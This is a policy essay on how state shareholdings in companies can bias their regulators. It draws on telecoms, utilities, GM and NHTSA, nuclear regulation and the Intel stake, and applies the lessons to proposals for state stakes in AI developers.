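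That comparison covers only telephone and energy companies. After Bortolotti and colleagues controlled for size, profits, debt and economic conditions, a larger state share was still associated with a higher value among the 57 telephone and energy companies when they had an independent regulator. Across all 88 companies, the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The results also depended on how many coalition partners or legislative chambers had to agree before a government could change policy. In the full sample, where governments faced few such checks, an extra ten percentage points of state ownership was associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.035 higher, or 2.5% of the average. Greece, Portugal, Spain and Italy scored lowest for checks over the period. Where governments faced many checks, as in Denmark and Germany, state ownership had no significant effect. Bortolotti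 and colleagues conclude that ministers who could interfere with regulators may have done so to benefit state-owned companies, and that investors noticed.

This evidence is indirect because it comes from share prices, not regulators' decisions. Investors might value state ownership because they expect cheap loans or a rescue. Bortolotti and colleagues cite research on privatised companies' bonds, in which each extra percentage point of state ownership reduced the interest premium by about 0.0075 percentage points. They reject the idea that state-owned companies were better run, because good management should raise a company's value under any political system. This argument is weaker against the expectation of a rescue, because a minister who faces few checks can more easily bail out a company as well as pressure a regulator.

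A more innocent explanation is that state-owned utilities gained because the new agencies stopped ministries from forcing them to hire too many people or charge too little. This could explain why the earlier discount disappeared, but it does not readily explain why, in countries with weak checks, companies with large state shareholdings ended up worth more than private ones.

### Public polluters in the United States

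Neither European study shows whether regulators punish state-owned firms less often when they break a rule. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined this question for public and private facilities under two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Their sample included more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, with records from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities, with records from 2010 to 2013 (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015). The penalty figures in the table come from the researchers' summary for an LSE blog.

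| Public facilities compared with private ones | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9% more likely to be out of compliance; 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations | 14% more health violations; 29% more likely to commit monitoring violations |
| Penalties for violators | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction; 20% less likely to be fined | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

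Public and private facilities differ more in how often they violate the rules than in most measures of punishment. A 1% or 3% gap in punishment would hardly matter to a plant manager. The gap in fines is larger. If regulators fined 10 of every 100 private violators, they would fine about 8 of every 100 public ones.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that obeying a rule has different consequences for public bodies and private firms, and that they resist rules in different ways. A town that needs a new water filter has to raise bills or taxes, which may lose the mayor votes. The mayor can also complain to a governor or a member of Congress, who will often listen. If the regulator fines the town, the people who drink the water pay the fine, so the regulator may reasonably decide that the town should spend the money on the filter instead.

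Public and private facilities may also differ in ways unrelated to ownership. If public plants tend to be older, for example, they might break the rules more often under any owner. And if their violations tend to be easier to correct, a fair regulator would fine them less often. The figures therefore show that regulators treated the two groups somewhat differently, but not that they would have fined the same plant more often if a private company had owned it.

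### Another government's plant and the state's own shares

Konisky and Teodoro's findings are sometimes relevant to a state that regulates its own investment, but the two situations differ in important ways. A federal official who inspects a city's power plant works for a government that does not own the plant and receives none of its profits. If the official is lenient, it is probably because the city has political influence and because fining it would pointlessly take money from its taxpayers. If the federal government owned 10% of OpenAI, a federal official regulating the company would work for a government that lost money when OpenAI's shares fell.

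Fines would also work better on OpenAI, because private investors would bear 90% of the cost and could pressure the managers. But a partly state-owned developer could gain political influence more easily than a city. It would already have contacts among the officials who managed the state's shares, whereas a city has to persuade officials in another government to take its side.

Most public water utilities also do not compete for customers, so if a regulator overlooks a missing test in one town, no company in the next town loses business. Anthropic could lose customers if a regulator were lenient towards OpenAI, and the study does not estimate that kind of harm.

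A state owner can also use its influence to make a company obey the rules. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) studied the effects of a new accountability system for executives of Chinese state firms. Among firms whose largest shareholder held a relatively small stake, the system was associated with fewer environmental violations and a lower probability of any violation. The study's explanation is that outside discipline matters most when the main shareholder has less reason to watch the managers. This is some evidence against the assumption that state ownership always leads to laxity. But it concerns how the owner treats managers, and a fall in violations does not show whether inspectors treat state and private firms alike.

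### The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler

The United States once owned most of a carmaker while also regulating the safety of its cars. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the government rescued General Motors (GM) and Chrysler. *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (Goolsbee and Krueger, 2015) describes the rescue. In exchange, the Treasury received 60.8% of the new GM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. It also took a stake in Chrysler. The Treasury cut its GM stake to about a third when the company returned to the stock market in 2010, and sold its last shares in December 2013.

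The roles of owner and regulator were in different departments. The Treasury held the shares, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, investigated defects and could order recalls. The administration also promised to leave management alone and to sell as soon as it could. But both departments answered to a president who had staked much of his reputation on the rescue.

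It is unclear what the government wanted as a shareholder. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which monitored the rescue funds for Congress, complained that the Treasury had said at different times that it wanted to save jobs, earn the best return for taxpayers and exit quickly. Each goal would have given officials a slightly different reason to dislike a recall. A recall just before a share sale would have been the most awkward, because it could have lowered the price.

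### Suspicion over Toyota

The first accusations of favouritism concerned the treatment of Toyota, a competitor of GM. In early 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because of faulty accelerator pedals and other flaws. The Center for Public Integrity's *NHTSA doesn't analyze its recall data to ID worst car manufacturers* recounts that NHTSA fined Toyota more than $30 million for reporting defects too late. Critics suspected the administration of hurting Toyota to help GM.

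The Truth About Cars' *Poll* reports that 48% of Americans surveyed said the US government's shares in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating other carmakers, while 25% disagreed. Fewer, 25%, believed that officials had criticised Toyota to help GM, and 38% did not. Respondents seem to have distinguished fairly well between a conflict of interest and actual bias.

The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014) later made the case for bias. It contrasted the fine on Toyota with NHTSA's refusal to investigate complaints about stalling GM cars, even after several deaths. It also cited a news report that safety officials had temporarily held back findings that blamed most of the Toyota accidents on drivers. If true, holding them back would be more suspicious than the fine, since it is hard to think of a safety reason for it. But officials might have wanted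 to check the findings first, or to avoid embarrassment about their earlier statements.

Regulators also had good reasons to look closely at Toyota. Media Matters' *Conservative media, USA Today promote idea of Obama administration conspiracy against Toyota* (2010) reproduces one critic's claims, including figures from Consumer Reports. Toyota accounted for 41% of complaints to NHTSA about sudden acceleration in 2008 models, but only 18% of the American market. Relative to sales, it drew about three times as many of these complaints as all other makes combined. The numbers were small, with only 52 complaints about Toyota, but they do not suggest that officials picked the company at random.

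Before the scandal, NHTSA had been fairly lenient with Toyota. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective* reports that the agency investigated the company's runaway cars eight times and ordered only two small recalls, of floor mats and carpet panels. The state owned no part of Toyota, so state ownership cannot explain this leniency. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* points out that NHTSA did not test cars itself and relied heavily on paperwork from carmakers. Such an agency might be slow to act against any manufacturer and then overreact to press coverage.

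GM recalled about 4 million vehicles in 2010, compared with about 1.5 million for Chrysler and just over 500,000 for Ford, according to preliminary figures in Claims Journal (2010). Ford had no state shareholder, but its lower total is only weak evidence that the government was not shielding GM. Carmakers start many recalls themselves, and the totals depend on how many cars each company sold and how bad they were. A protected company with very poor cars could still recall more of them than an unprotected company with good ones.

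### The ignition switch

In early 2014, about two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which could stop the airbags from working. By the end of March the recall covered 2.2 million vehicles in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014). GM had known of a problem with the switch since 2001.

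Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that Peter Flaherty, the president of a conservative watchdog group, had asked a congressional committee to find out whether state ownership had influenced the government's failure to act. By May, GM had recalled a record 13.6 million vehicles that year for various defects. The Federalist's *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars* (2014) linked these recalls to the sale of the government's shares.

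All the cars in the first recalls dated from before GM's reorganisation in 2009. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think*, which asserts that GM got off lightly, reports that NHTSA knew in 2007 of possible trouble with the airbags but opened no formal investigation. GM was then an ordinary private company, so state ownership cannot have caused the original mistake, although it might have discouraged officials from correcting it between 2009 and 2013.

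The later recalls are weak evidence too. The ignition scandal led GM to search its records for other hazards, which alone would have produced a burst of recalls. The burst began soon after the state sold its shares, but also soon after GM got into serious trouble with Congress.

NHTSA's failings seem to have been general. Schlabs (2015), in *Getting Defective Vehicles Off the Road*, describes an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that raised serious questions about how well the government found and fixed defects. Steinzor (2015) describes how both Democrats and Republicans attacked NHTSA at hearings after the GM recalls. NHTSA then became stricter. Law360 (2015) reports that the agency responded to the audit by singling out Fiat Chrysler for its handling of earlier recalls. Fiat Chrysler was one of the rescued companies, but the government no longer owned any of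 it by then.

### A test nobody seems to have made

Researchers could test the suspicion about GM more rigorously by comparing how often NHTSA investigated similar serious complaints about GM and Ford. The comparison would allow for changes that affected the whole agency, such as budget cuts. As an invented example, suppose NHTSA investigated 10% of these complaints for each company before 2009, but 6% for GM and 9% for Ford while the Treasury owned GM shares. GM's rate would have fallen by three percentage points more than Ford's. If GM's rate then recovered after 2013, favouritism would become a fairly plausible explanation.

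No published study appears to have made this comparison, so it is unclear whether NHTSA treated the rescued companies differently. The necessary records exist, and Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) used data on NHTSA's defect investigations to study how the agency makes decisions. The results of such a comparison would still be open to argument. GM closed plants and dropped three brands after the rescue, so its later cars were not quite comparable with its earlier ones. The publicity about Toyota also changed what drivers complained about.

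### Evidence on minority stakes

Much of this evidence concerns companies that the state controlled. The American water utilities and power plants were wholly public, and the Treasury owned most of GM until late 2010. The European studies are more useful for a government considering a 5% or 10% stake in an AI developer, because they include many minority stakes.

In 2003, five of the 15 governments in the telephone study owned none of their country's old telephone company, seven owned less than half, and three owned half or more. The fees below are simple averages of Edwards and Waverman's published country figures, not adjusted for costs or the regulator's independence.

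| State's share in 2003 | Countries | Average fee per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.59 eurocents |
| 3.5% to 47.2% | 7 | 0.79 eurocents |
| The same group without Finland | 6 | 0.68 eurocents |
| 50% or more | 3 | 0.71 eurocents |

Finland had by far the highest fee in Europe, but it was unusual because dozens of local companies shared its market. Excluding Finland, fees were still about 16% higher in countries with minority stakes than in those with none. The groups are far too small to prove anything, but the comparison does not support the idea that a state loses interest in a firm once its stake falls below 50%.

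The full calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the state's share. If so, a 10% stake under an average regulator would raise the fee by 0.04 to 0.05 eurocents, or about 4% of the average. This increase is small, although Cave's estimate suggests that it could still matter to a new competitor. The 4% figure is also a guess, because in both 1998 and 2003 Italy was the only country whose share was above zero but below 19%.

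The two European studies differ on which companies had state owners. Edwards and Waverman treated Portugal Telecom as fully private in 2003. Bortolotti and colleagues, who also counted shares held through other companies, such as a state-owned bank, put the Portuguese government's control at 12.7% in 2005. If Edwards and Waverman missed such indirect holdings, some of the companies they classed as private had a government shareholder, and they may have underestimated the effect of state ownership.

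In the study of market values, the state's average share was about 27%, including companies in which it held nothing. When the economists replaced the exact share with a split at 30%, companies above 30% were worth no more than those below, except in countries where governments faced few checks. A minority stake may therefore be enough to bring favours, but mainly where ministers already have a lot of freedom.

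### From telephones and cars to AI

The telephone study's most relevant finding for AI is probably that bias could enter through technical choices. Regulators had to decide how to measure the cost of a call when experts disagreed, and their choice shifted money between a state-owned company and its competitors. A regulator who tests AI models has even more freedom, because there is no settled method for deciding how dangerous a model is.

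The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. A telephone fee is a single number that is easy to compare across countries, and the European Commission published benchmarks based on the three lowest fees. This put pressure on regulators who set high fees. An AI regulator would have few foreign decisions to compare with its own, so favouritism could last longer. On the other hand, AI regulators would have more reason to fear blame than telecoms regulators did, because an unjustified telephone fee injured nobody.

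The result about political checks is harder to apply to the United States. The president faces a separate Congress and independent courts, which would normally suggest a smaller effect, but these checks do little against informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 Sol.

The car industry is the closest parallel in one respect, because a government that owned shares in a manufacturer had to decide whether its products were safe. There is still no good answer about whether the government favoured that manufacturer, despite thousands of complaints, decades of crash records and a dozen large manufacturers to compare. Favouritism may be harder to detect in AI, where there are fewer developers and products change faster. If a model helps a criminal to attack a hospital, investigators may never learn which one.

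The small number of firms would also make bias hard to detect statistically. Suppose that four developers each submit three major models a year to a safety agency. The agency takes an average of 10 days to approve models from the developer the state partly owns and 15 days for the others. If approval times typically vary by about 10 days for unrelated reasons, the uncertainty in the difference after one year is

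10 × √(1/3 + 1/9) ≈ 6.7 days,

which is larger than the difference itself. Researchers usually want a difference to be at least twice the uncertainty before they rule out chance. They would have to wait about seven years. (The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the agency keeps the same rules throughout.) By then, a head start of five days on every launch might already have helped to decide which developers survived.

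## What makes a regulator independent of the state as owner

Because favouritism is hard to detect afterwards, a state that owns shares in a company has to protect the company's regulator in advance. Edwards and Waverman's study of telephone companies suggests that this can work, since state-owned companies had a smaller advantage where regulators had more legal protection. But governments use "independent" for very different arrangements, from a separate team on another floor to a commission whose members the president cannot fire at will. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court largely ruled out such commissions.

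### Who can appoint, dismiss, fund, instruct and overrule

A government can influence a regulator by appointing or dismissing its head, setting its budget, giving it instructions or reversing its decisions. If the person who holds these powers is also responsible for the state's shares, the regulator depends on the owner, even if the two are formally separate. The table shows who typically holds each power, though this varies by country.

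| Arrangement | Appoints | Dismisses | Funds | Instructs | Overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff in one ministry | The minister | The minister, within civil service rules | The minister | The minister | The minister |
| Separate ministries | The regulating minister | The regulating minister | The regulating minister, after bargaining with the finance ministry | The regulating minister or the head of government | The head of government or the cabinet |
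| Regulator protected by statute | The government, often with the legislature's consent | The government, but only for reasons listed in law | The legislature, or fees from the industry | Nobody | The courts |

Separate staff within one ministry can keep confidential test results from the people who manage the shares. They offer little protection against a minister who wants a particular answer, because she has all five powers over both teams. With separate ministries, the minister who holds the shares has to persuade a colleague, who may have political or personal reasons to refuse. But if they disagree, the dispute goes to a president or prime minister who is responsible for both the shares and the rules.

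A protective statute gives a regulator formal independence. *Independence in practice* is a regulator's actual freedom to decide against the government's wishes, and it can be weaker or stronger than the formal kind. A regulator with a secure five-year term has a reason to please the government in her final year if she wants a second term. An official whom a minister could fire tomorrow may be fairly safe if firing her would cause a scandal. The best evidence of independence in practice is a record of regulators making decisions the government opposed and keeping their jobs.

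### The European rules on telecoms and AI

Article 6 of the European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) requires regulators to be legally distinct from every company that provides telecoms networks, equipment or services, and to work independently of them. Countries that still own or control a telecoms company must also ensure "effective structural separation of the regulatory function from activities associated with ownership or control".

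The offices that appoint a telephone company's directors, vote the state's shares and collect its dividends must be organisationally separate from the office that sets the company's fees. A promise of fairness from officials who do both jobs would not be enough. The government doesn't have to sell its shares. In 2025, for example, Germany held more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom through its finance ministry and a state development bank, while the network regulator came under other ministries. A similar rule covers local authorities that own a telecoms company and also decide who may dig up the roads to lay cables.

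Article 6 alone would leave a regulator exposed to the rest of the government, so the articles after it limit the government's other powers over the regulator. A regulator's head must have a term of at least three years, and the government may dismiss her early only if she no longer meets conditions set in law before her appointment. She may not take instructions on her regulatory tasks, and only appeal bodies, such as courts, may suspend or overturn her decisions. The regulator also has its own budget.

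Governments have tried to get around such protections. In 2013, Spain merged its telecoms regulator into a larger authority and ended the terms of two of the regulator's board members early. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016, under an earlier version of these rules, that the merger could justify the dismissals only if Spanish law had safeguards for the regulator's independence.

Germany objected on principle to strong regulatory independence in a dispute over energy. Its government had set rules for calculating electricity and gas network charges, which the European Commission considered the regulator's job. Germany replied that an authority making such choices needed democratic legitimacy through parliament and the government. Pitruzzella (2021), an adviser to the European Court of Justice, considered both the regulator's exclusive powers and Germany's argument about democratic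 legitimacy in the opinion *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany*. The court ruled against Germany later that year. The British judges in the Alconbury case had been much more willing to leave such choices to a minister.

The EU's AI Act has weaker safeguards for independence than the telecoms code. Article 70 requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Unlike the telecoms code, it does not mention state ownership, require structural separation, or set a minimum term for the head of an authority. A country could probably put its AI regulator in the ministry that holds its technology investments. A competitor would then have to argue that the arrangement made impartiality impossible, whereas under the telecoms code it could object to the structure itself.

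For the most capable models, however, the European Commission is the supervisor, while national governments invest in the developers. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has backed the AI developer Mistral, but French officials do not enforce the AI Act's rules on Mistral's general-purpose models. France can lobby the Commission on Mistral's behalf but cannot dismiss the officials who enforce the rules.

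### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once had a single agency to promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 directed it to both encourage and license private reactors. The AEC also had an owner's interest, because until 1964 private companies could not own reactor fuel and had to get it from the government.

The conflict soon showed in the AEC's handling of a reactor near Detroit. In 1956, the AEC's safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be confident that the experimental design would be safe on that site. The AEC withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit. Ten years later, some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt. The AEC might have issued the permit even without its promotional role, since it could still demand more evidence before the reactor started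 up. But that role helps explain why it kept the report secret.

In 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulators their own director, who reported to the five commissioners rather than to the manager in charge of promotion. The change separated the staff but left the regulators short of money for research. Until 1973, the division that developed new reactors also controlled most research on reactor safety. Its head gave a future type of reactor priority over experiments on emergency cooling for the plants that companies were already building. Regulators who suspected that a cooling system might fail depended on that division to pay for the test.

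Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC got its own research office, and its members had fixed terms and protection against dismissal without cause. It could also be strict with the state's own reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the federal government owns outright, shut all five of its working reactors in 1985 over safety problems and did not restart any until 1988, with the NRC's approval.

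But the NRC inherited most of its staff and rules from the AEC. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new agency. The split had removed a duty to promote nuclear power but could not by itself change which risks inspectors had learned to regard as reasonable. The split also left the president in charge of appointments. In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The next month he fired one of its commissioners.

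### A share of Westinghouse's success

The government then acquired a financial interest in the reactors the NRC licenses. In October 2025, it made an agreement with Cameco and Brookfield, the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse. According to S&P Global (2025), the government would arrange financing for new Westinghouse reactors worth at least $80 billion and help obtain their permits and approvals. In return, it would receive 20% of any cash above $17.5 billion that Westinghouse paid out to its owners.

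The government receives this right only after it makes a final investment decision and signs contracts to complete the $80 billion of reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment*. If that happens by January 2029, and Westinghouse would then be worth at least $30 billion on the stock market, the government can also require the company to go public. Its interest would then become a warrant for 20% of the market value above $17.5 billion. The warrant would be worth about $2.5 billion if Westinghouse were valued at $30 billion, and about $6.5 billion if it were valued at $50 billion.

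Federal permits are part of what the government is offering. BIC Magazine says the partners expect the government to add value with its "financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic tools". A private investor could supply the money but not the regulatory tools. This doesn't mean the NRC will approve an unsafe plant. It has already certified Westinghouse's main design, and two of these reactors run in Georgia. But a commissioner who delayed the next one would now also delay a payment to the government that appointed her.

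The arrangement is still incomplete. In June 2026, the Department of Energy announced a conditional $17.5 billion loan package for new reactors (Winnipeg Free Press' *Cameco cheers US$17.5-billion conditional loan package for new U.S. reactors* (2026)). That is less than a quarter of the $80 billion. The next month, Westinghouse confidentially filed a draft plan to sell shares to the public. World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026) still described Cameco and Brookfield as its joint owners.

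### What the Commerce Department got from Intel

The US government already owns shares in Intel. On 22 August 2025, the company agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares in exchange for $8.87 billion. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, $5.7 billion of this comes from accelerated CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price at the time.

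The deal that gave the United States shares in Intel also released the company from most of its obligations under the original grant agreement, so the government gave up some control over how Intel used the money. Trump said that the United States had got the shares for nothing, since Intel had already won the grants, but that depends on whether the lost control counts as payment.

More than a third of the shares went into escrow, and Intel releases them as the Secure Enclave money arrives. The department also received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At early November's share price of about $55, the warrants would be worth roughly $8.5 billion, largely at the other shareholders' expense. A private investor might want Intel to sell the foundry, which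 lost $10.4 billion in four quarters. The warrants make a sale much more expensive, so they serve industrial policy more than financial return.

The US government's shares in Intel carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said before the deal that they would be non-voting and that the government had no intention of meddling in Intel's business (Fortune, 2025). The Commerce Department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it may vote freely on a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The commitment to vote with the board limits political interference in board elections. It also protects Intel's managers, because the company's largest shareholder would normally have to vote against a dissident shareholder's attempt to replace them.

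Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the holding at about $61 billion at the share price's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Intel has issued more shares since the deal, including to Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, so the full 433.3 million shares would have been 8.6% of the 5.02 billion that Intel reported for March 2026, down from 9.9% at the time of the agreement. The department could not sell during the first year, and since late August 2026 it has been able to sell only through large offerings to many investors.

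Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in a Delaware federal court on 10 April 2026 to challenge the deal (Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026)). According to case documents summarised in Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation and said that rejecting it would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board found the terms unattractive but approved a deal two days later.

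Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomes the suit because Congress has done little to question the government's legal basis for such deals. A ruling against the government could undo the purchase, but the department would keep its powers over exports and AI testing.

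### Four jobs under one secretary

Lutnick's department can affect Intel's value in several ways besides voting its shares.

| Part of the Commerce Department | Work | Possible effect on Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor investment officials | Manage CHIPS Act deals and follow Intel's progress | Look after the state's investment |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses exports of advanced chips; investigates whether imports threaten national security | Can restrict sales by Intel or its competitors; its findings can lead to tariffs on foreign chips |
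| International Trade Administration | Investigates subsidised or unfairly cheap imports | Its findings can lead to extra duties on competing products |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests AI models | Small and indirect, through demand for data-centre chips |

The president makes the final decision on national security tariffs after the secretary has reported to him and advised him. Lutnick heads all four offices, so the department has at most separation by staff, and his position is much like that of Monroeville's mayor.

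Intel warned investors about this conflict in its filing, noting that the government's interests may differ from other shareholders' and that the government has "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. It said this combination might put off potential partners. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, where governments might treat it as a state-backed company and apply their rules on foreign subsidies.

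The Commerce Department also gets more information from Intel than the contract suggests. Intel announced the stake as passive, with no board seat or special information rights. According to 龙's *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, visits Commerce officials about once a month and regularly phones Lutnick about customers and progress. Intel's finance chief briefs the department's head of chip policy every quarter. The department subsidises chip factories, so it has good reasons to ask about them and might hold similar meetings even if it owned no shares. But these conversations would also be useful to a large shareholder, and other investors don't take part in them.

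### Has the department favoured Intel?

The department's structure creates a conflict of interest but does not show that anybody has acted on it. The most serious evidence concerns Apple. In August 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. In meetings there, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which also summarises the *Journal*'s report. Apple got an exemption from the tariff after it promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

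If the account is right, officials promoted one chipmaker to a customer that needed a favour from them. Cult of Mac points out that the *Journal* did not present giving Intel business as an explicit condition of the exemption. Apple may also have had commercial reasons to deal with Intel, which reportedly charged about 25% less than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC for comparable advanced chips. Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* reported in June 2026 that the companies were still discussing a deal when Trump announced one, and that the announcement surprised Intel's executives.

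It is harder to show that the shares caused the favour. Apple's tariff talks began before the government agreed to buy the shares, and the administration already wanted more chips made in America, so industrial policy can explain the original request. But Wccftech, also citing the *Journal*, reported that Trump later praised Intel to Cook and mentioned the tens of billions of dollars its shares had earned for the government. By then he had at least two reasons to help Intel, and even he would find it difficult to say how much each one mattered.

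Other companies may favour Intel without any request from an official. While the stake was under discussion, Fortune reported that some analysts wondered whether companies would order more Intel chips to please the president. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel the month after the government's deal, when Nvidia needed export licences from the Commerce Department. Nvidia may just have seen a good investment, and Intel's shares did rise. But if a company buys from Intel because it hopes for a licence, the state's shareholding has distorted competition, even if the licensing officials never think about Intel.

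Another suspicious episode, largely unrelated to Intel, concerns Nvidia's sales to China. Axios reported in November 2026 that Lutnick had again stalled restrictions on these sales, even though its sources said Trump had approved action three times. The government receives a share of the revenue from the sales, which gives it a financial reason to delay, but Lutnick could also believe that the restrictions would hurt American industry. Whatever his reason, the report suggests that a minister can obstruct a decision the president has made.

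So far, no comparable evidence shows that the department has given Intel easier export licences or that its AI testers have considered Intel's share price. The case for separation doesn't depend on such evidence. If another department held the shares, officials could urge Apple to buy American chips without also protecting their own department's investment, so their motives would be easier to judge.

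### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

Moving the shares to another department would still leave both departments under the president. Since 1935, Congress had been able to limit his control over some regulators by creating commissions whose members he could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

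In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection against removal without cause.

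On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use it must answer to him, which they do only if he can remove them. The majority had no doubt that the FTC uses executive power, because it makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except possibly for bodies with no executive power.

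Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice. She found it hard to see why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be different. In a separate ruling the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the court protected the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that decision narrow because the court faulted the administration for not letting the governor Lisa Cook argue her case before dismissing her.

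Although the *Slaughter* ruling formally concerns only the FTC, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The NRC is very likely one of these commissions, because it issues binding rules and licences and its members had the same protection as the FTC's. The 1974 split still separates the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it therefore no longer reliably protects the regulators from a president who wants Westinghouse to sell more reactors.

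### Independence from a president who directs the shares

Suppose Congress created an AI safety commission with power to block dangerous models, while the Treasury held 5% of OpenAI. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could fire them as soon as they made a decision he disliked. He could also dismiss the Treasury Secretary for selling the shares too early. Protection from dismissal is the main test of independence, and the commission would have hardly more of it than an ordinary ministry.

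Congress could still make interference slower and more visible. It would control the commission's budget and could require published reasons, open hearings and public records of contacts with the White House. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting when it has too few members, and supermajority voting, which could require a commissioner from the minority party to agree. Courts could overturn a decision if the commission ignored its own evidence.

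A quorum requirement could help or harm safety, depending on what happens when the commission can't act. If developers needed its approval before a release, a president who fired three of five commissioners would stop every developer's launches, including OpenAI's, and lower the value of the state's shares. If developers could release their models unless the commission objected, the president could help OpenAI by firing the same three and leaving their seats empty. Suing would not help much in that case, because American judges rarely review an agency's decision not to act.

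A body with no power over companies might be easier to protect from the president. The Supreme Court left room to shield officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal, so Congress could perhaps create a laboratory that only tests models and publishes the results. It could also give this work to the Government Accountability Office, which belongs to Congress and whose head the president cannot fire. Neither could stop a release, but if OpenAI's model failed a published test and the president's commission approved it anyway, the commission would have to explain why. The president also cannot fire state regulators, though federal law could leave them nothing to regulate.

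Staff below the top may also be less secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers, and that its reasoning may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. A regulator's engineer who found a flaw in a state-backed model would face this uncertainty until a court resolved it.

No federal agency with ordinary regulatory powers now has dependable legal independence from the president. An agency might still be independent in practice if the president would lose votes in Congress or alarm investors by firing its head. That protection depends on political conditions, and it would probably be weakest if millions of voters expected a dividend from the company the agency was investigating.

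Protecting the shareholder may be legally easier than protecting the regulator. The Supreme Court connects the Federal Reserve's special status with the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816. The federal government owned a fifth of the shares in each bank. A public fund that passively held AI shares might claim to belong to the same tradition, although no court has considered the idea. The claim would be much weaker if the fund used its votes as Sanders's bill intends.

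## Using shares in place of regulation

US presidents can now fire most of the people who might regulate an AI developer, so keeping those people away from the state's shares protects them less than it used to. This strengthens the case that a government should deliberately combine the roles of owner and regulator if it could prevent a disaster sooner by voting on a developer's board than by writing rules. China has combined the roles at some of its internet companies, and the United States has done something similar with a steelmaker.

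### The case for combining the roles

Suppose OpenAI's engineers discover, days before a launch, that the new model can shut down hospital networks. An outside regulator might learn this only after an attack and, if no existing rule covered the model, might then need a year to write one. A director representing the state could hear about the problem in time to try to stop the launch, even if no statute mentioned hospital networks.

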